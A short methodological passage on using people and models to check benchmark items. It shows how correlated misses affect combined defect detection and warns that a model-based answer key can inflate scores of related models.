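To compare people and models as checkers of benchmark items, designers can give both the same rubric and the same sample seeded with known defects. They should record which defects each checker misses, as well as how many it catches and how many sound items it rejects. Suppose a person catches 80% of defects. A second person who also catches 80%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the first person's, would leave 10.4% of defects unnoticed by both. A model that catches only 70% would leave 6% if its misses were independent of the first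 person's, so the model would be the better addition even though it catches fewer defects on its own.

The same comparison should cover the models that the benchmark will rank. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. A model that helps to check a benchmark could inflate the scores of related models in the same way.
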